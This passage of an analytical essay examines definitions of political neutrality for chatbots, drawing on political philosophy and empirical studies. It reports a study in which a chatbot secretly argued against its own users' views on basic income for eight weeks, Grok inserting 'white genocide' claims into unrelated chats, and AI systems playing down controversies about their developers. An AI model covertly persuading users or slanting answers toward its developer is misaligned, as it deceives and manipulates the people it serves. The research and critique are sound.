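The two-paragraph model treats both sides alike, so comparing its answers will never reveal that one of the paragraphs is false. Approval ratings may not reveal it either. Suppose an accurate answer about vaccines and autism is rated 0.85 by people who accept the evidence and 0.30 by people who believe there is a link, while an answer with two equal paragraphs is rated 0.55 and 0.60. Neither answer is rated higher by both groups, so both are on the frontier, and the formula selects the two-paragraph answer because its gap is 0.05 instead of 0.55.

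Stray and colleagues tested only questions of value. They argue that few real controversies are purely factual, because people also disagree about which sources and methods to trust. That reasonably describes many policy disputes, but the paragraph about vaccines is still false.

In an earlier essay, Stray suggested that a chatbot would be tiresome if it hedged for everyone about a fact as well supported as the shape of the earth. But a flat-earther, Stray wrote, should perhaps get the best arguments for a flat earth along with the more convincing ones against it. This approach is sensible, but it violates asker invariance because the answer depends on what the user believes.

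### Why no test implies another

Another chatbot fails only mirrored requests. It has a balanced default answer and describes both sides' views accurately, but it writes campaign speeches only for progressive positions, whoever asks. One more fails only the ideological Turing test. It has a balanced default answer and writes equally strong essays for both sides, but fills them with arguments from economics journals that neither side recognises as its own reasons.

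The advocate model fails only the approval test. A version of the agreeing model that gives a balanced answer whenever it can't tell the user's politics could fail only asker invariance. A chatbot can therefore fail any one of these four requirements and pass the other three, so the four are logically independent. Counterfactual fairness is also separate from asker invariance, since the examples of the café owner and the accountant showed that a chatbot can satisfy either one and violate the other.

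Independent requirements can still be compatible. A chatbot with a balanced default, equally good essays and recognisable accounts of each view could pass all four, at least on questions of value. Dai and Xiao compare political neutrality to fairness in prediction, where three common measures provably can't all hold unless the predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates, but no such theorem applies here.

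### Leaving the user's beliefs unchanged

Another possible definition ignores the answers and looks at the user. A judge sees someone's opinion and guesses whether they gave it before or after talking to the chatbot. If $B_0$ is the opinion before and $B_1$ the opinion after, the requirement is that for every set $S$ of opinions,

$$\Pr[B_1 \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[B_0 \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with $B_0$ and $B_1$ exchanged. This appeals to people who want machines to stay out of politics.

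Stray explains how a developer could build such a system and why it would be a bad idea. The developer would measure users' voting intentions before and after each conversation and train the model to minimize the difference. But this would penalize changes of mind whether the reasons for them were good or bad. Suppose a supporter of the $15 minimum wage asks about a new study that found heavy job losses in their county. An honest summary might change their view, so the model would learn to leave out the finding, argue against it or lie about it. Stray and colleagues call such a machine "pathological".

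The choice of baseline can make this worse. If a user's opinion has to match what it was before the conversation, the requirement also rewards the model for undoing the effect of anything the user read in the meantime. Comparing users with similar people who never talked to the chatbot would remove that incentive, but the model would still have to withhold persuasive facts.

The definition also allows models that most people would call biased. The agreeing model confirms what users already think, so it would pass if the tester recorded only whether users support the increase. A test on the whole population could also miss large changes. If 10% of users switch from supporting to opposing the increase and another 10% switch the other way, total support stays the same.

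### How far chatbots change political views

Chatbots can persuade people when instructed to. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), 1,523 Americans considered policy proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes, in most cases after a three-minute conversation with a model. Models told to argue for one side moved people's positions about 10.6 percentage points further toward that side than models left to talk naturally.

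Without that instruction, the measured effect was −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, even though the researchers had chosen the models that leaned most liberal and most conservative on each topic. A slanted model could therefore pass a test of its effects, at least over three minutes.

Earlier evidence points the other way. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models made people up to two points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The researchers hadn't told the models to persuade, but had told them to include their "own subjective thoughts". That instruction may explain part of the difference, and the experiment measured support for a candidate rather than for a policy proposal.

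The longest test so far suggests that hidden persuasion is much weaker than open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 people use a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

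| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 point (not significant) | 21 points |
| Typical length of the passages naming the policy, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The hidden chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. This explains only part of the gap in effect between the hidden argument and the open conversation. Among people who did get the hidden argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

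These results are reassuring about everyday use, though a one-point shift could decide a close election and a company could push harder than the researchers did. They also count against defining neutrality by its effects. The hidden chatbot worked against its own users, yet it barely changed their beliefs. It also pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, so a survey of average support would have shown even less change. Velez and colleagues suggest auditing a chatbot's responses instead, because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in them.

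### Procedure, aim and effect

Political philosophers had a similar argument about the state. John Rawls distinguished three ways a government might be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Neutrality of procedure means that it can justify how it decides without appealing to contested moral values. Neutrality of aim means that it doesn't set out to promote one way of life over another. Neutrality of effect means that its policies don't in fact favour any way of life.

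Rawls thought his own theory was neutral in aim but not in procedure or effect. According to Dai and Xiao, he considered neutrality of effect plainly impossible, since institutions such as schools inevitably influence which ways of life people adopt. The no-persuasion definition is neutrality of effect for a chatbot, and it has the same problem, because people who learn something sometimes change their minds.

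Neutrality of aim is too weak by itself. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) describes legislators who make the majority's religion official because this will strengthen the state's authority. They don't consider the religion true or valuable, so their aim is neutral, but they have still favoured one religion. A developer could likewise let a chatbot lean toward the majority's politics just to reduce complaints.

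A political lean can also arise without anyone intending it. Aldahoul and colleagues compared raw models from three families with versions trained to follow instructions. The raw models mostly answered survey questions like voters near the political centre, while the instruction-trained versions answered much more like strong Democrats. The training may have caused this shift without any political aim. The US executive order forbids developers to build in partisan judgments deliberately, so a model with an accidental lean could comply with that part of it.

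Patten proposes neutrality of treatment, under which the state helps or hinders rival ways of life equally, regardless of its intentions or the results. Definitions that compare a chatbot's answers are closest to this idea. They cover what each side gets, which a tester can see, but not the developer's motives or the user's later opinions.

### The case that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible for AI. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. A moderate answer is also a political position, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Training data and human raters add further biases. Because a model's output varies, even a model that is balanced on average can give a particular user a slanted answer.

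Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, uses the minimum wage to illustrate the point about moderate positions. If one person wants $7 and another wants $15, $11 is equally far from both. If a third person wants $11, no figure is equally far from all three. A minimum wage of $1,000 is almost equally far from everyone, but nobody wants it. A chatbot that refuses every political question achieves equality in much the same way, by giving nobody an answer.

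This argument is stronger against governments than against chatbots, because a law has to set one wage, while an answer can describe three proposals. It still applies to chatbots, though, since they have to decide which proposals to include and in what order.

The philosopher Joseph Raz raised a deeper difficulty about the baseline. In an example that Iwasa quotes, Uruguay has no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia, which are at war, but could sell one of them something it badly needs. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay must start selling to stay neutral, even though starting to sell would ordinarily be understood as breaking its neutrality. Wojciech Sadurski replied that Uruguay hinders nobody, because both armies made their plans without expecting its help. Iwasa objects that expectations vary. Expectations also change over time. Once campaign volunteers are used to getting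 speeches from a chatbot, a sudden refusal could hinder them, though it wouldn't have a few years earlier.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues therefore want developers to approximate neutrality, and they define their eight techniques formally. In the definitions, $M$ is the AI system, $x$ is the question and $k$ is a threshold.

| Technique | Formal definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
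| Refusal | $M(x)=\emptyset$ | Give no answer |
| Avoidance | $\text{dist}(M(x),\{y^*\})>k$ | Stay far from the answer $y^*$ that the user wants |
| Reasonable pluralism | $M(x)=\{y_i\}_{i=1}^m$ | Present all $m$ reasonable views |
| Output transparency | $M(x)=\{y_i, b(i)\}$ | Give a view and label its bias |
| Uniform neutrality | $M(x \mid K)\approx M(x \mid L)$ | Answer alike whatever the facts about the user, $K$ or $L$ |
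| Reflective neutrality | $\forall U_j$, use $M_j$ | Give each user a system with that user's bias, $j$ |
| System transparency | $M_i, B(i)$ | Describe the whole system's bias |
| Neutrality through diversity | $\text{Var}(\{M_i(x)\}_{i=1}^n)>k$ | Have $n$ systems that differ enough from one another |

Each of the imaginary chatbots fits an item on this list. The uniform model satisfies uniform neutrality, the agreeing model satisfies reflective neutrality, and the two-paragraph model is a careless form of reasonable pluralism. No system can satisfy both uniform and reflective neutrality if its users disagree, so a developer who promises to "approximate neutrality" commits to very little unless it says which technique it will use.

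The diversity formula also has a gap, because variance measures how spread out the systems are, not where they stand. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), three systems at −9, −5 and −1 have the same variance as three at −4, 0 and 4. When Aldahoul and colleagues compared 41 models with American voters on 46 policy questions, the models differed widely from one another, but all were on the Democratic side.

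Fisher and colleagues support their approach with Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But Iwasa reads Raz as arguing that a state can't even approximate neutrality. The two readings are compatible if degrees of neutrality make sense only relative to a baseline. A tester can tell whether one chatbot's mirrored essays are closer in quality than another's, but not how close either chatbot is to neutrality in general.

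### A limited neutrality

Patten offers the best reply to the charge that neutrality is impossible. Critics usually attack neutrality as a principle that stands above all other values, but people often have ordinary, partisan reasons for being neutral in a particular dispute. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. That motive isn't neutral between all values, but the United States can still be neutral between Denmark and Norway.

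On this view, a chatbot's neutrality can rest on values that are not themselves neutral. A developer can admit to valuing tolerance and users' freedom to make up their own minds, and commit to treating certain positions alike because of those values. The same values also limit that commitment. For Patten, the state owes no neutrality to people who would deny others the freedom they claim for themselves, and its reason to be neutral can be outweighed by other important considerations. A developer could similarly put factual accuracy ahead of neutrality. Patten's argument is about governments, which have power over everyone, so it applies less directly to a company whose users can switch to a competitor.

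*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a practical version. Senior experts developed a flowchart that sorts prompts by type and then applies rules for each type, with examples of passing and failing answers. The final verdict is "approximate neutrality", so far only between left and right. The paper doesn't claim that its definitions are the only or best ones.

Such a limited claim is still useful because outsiders can check it and dispute its terms. It should also name the model version. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

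### Interests outside all the definitions

Every definition that relies on sides leaves somebody out. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing sides with a method that guarantees a place to any like-minded group of at least $n/k$ people, where $n$ is the population and $k$ is the number of sides. If a study can handle three sides, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a third of the population. If it can handle five, the threshold is a fifth, so a view held by 15% of people could still be missing from every test. Because the guarantee depends on how many people hold a view, it also doesn't cover a good idea that few have heard of yet.

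Some biases favor neither the left nor the right. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 neutrally worded issues from Sweden's 2026 election. Grok mostly supported the proposition as written on 50 issues and DeepSeek on 38, but no model mostly opposed the proposition on any issue. The propositions pointed in various political directions, so a model that tended to agree could look balanced on a left-right scale while consistently helping whoever made the proposal. According to the paper, the choice and wording of the issues may explain part of the pattern.

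Bias in favor of the developer is another example. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about their own developers more than those about other companies. If progressives and conservatives get the same flattering account, asker invariance holds, and a test made up of partisan pairs would not cover the subject.

The definitions also don't test which topics an AI raises. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. If every user had received those claims, ε would have been 0. Velez and colleagues steered users more subtly. When they found that few users were reaching the subject of basic income, they added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Within three weeks, the share of users in the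 hidden-persuasion group who had encountered the subject rose from a third to 60%. Everyone in the study saw the same story and suggestions, so comparing users would not have revealed the steering. The graders used by Phan and colleagues look for "cherry-picking" within answers, but only on topics the tester has chosen.

Finally, equal treatment can affect the two sides very differently when one is more powerful. In an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, which Iwasa discusses, two quarrelling children each ask their father for support. If he helps both equally or helps neither, the older and stronger child wins. Equal help from a chatbot could favor either the weaker or the stronger side. A dishwasher who writes a clumsy letter to Congress about the minimum wage gains more from a good draft than a restaurant chain that already employs lobbyists. But the chain can afford to have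 the chatbot write 10,000 letters and to run a campaign around them. The chatbot gets the same mirror symmetry score in both cases, because the grader compares the quality of the letters, not how many each side can send.
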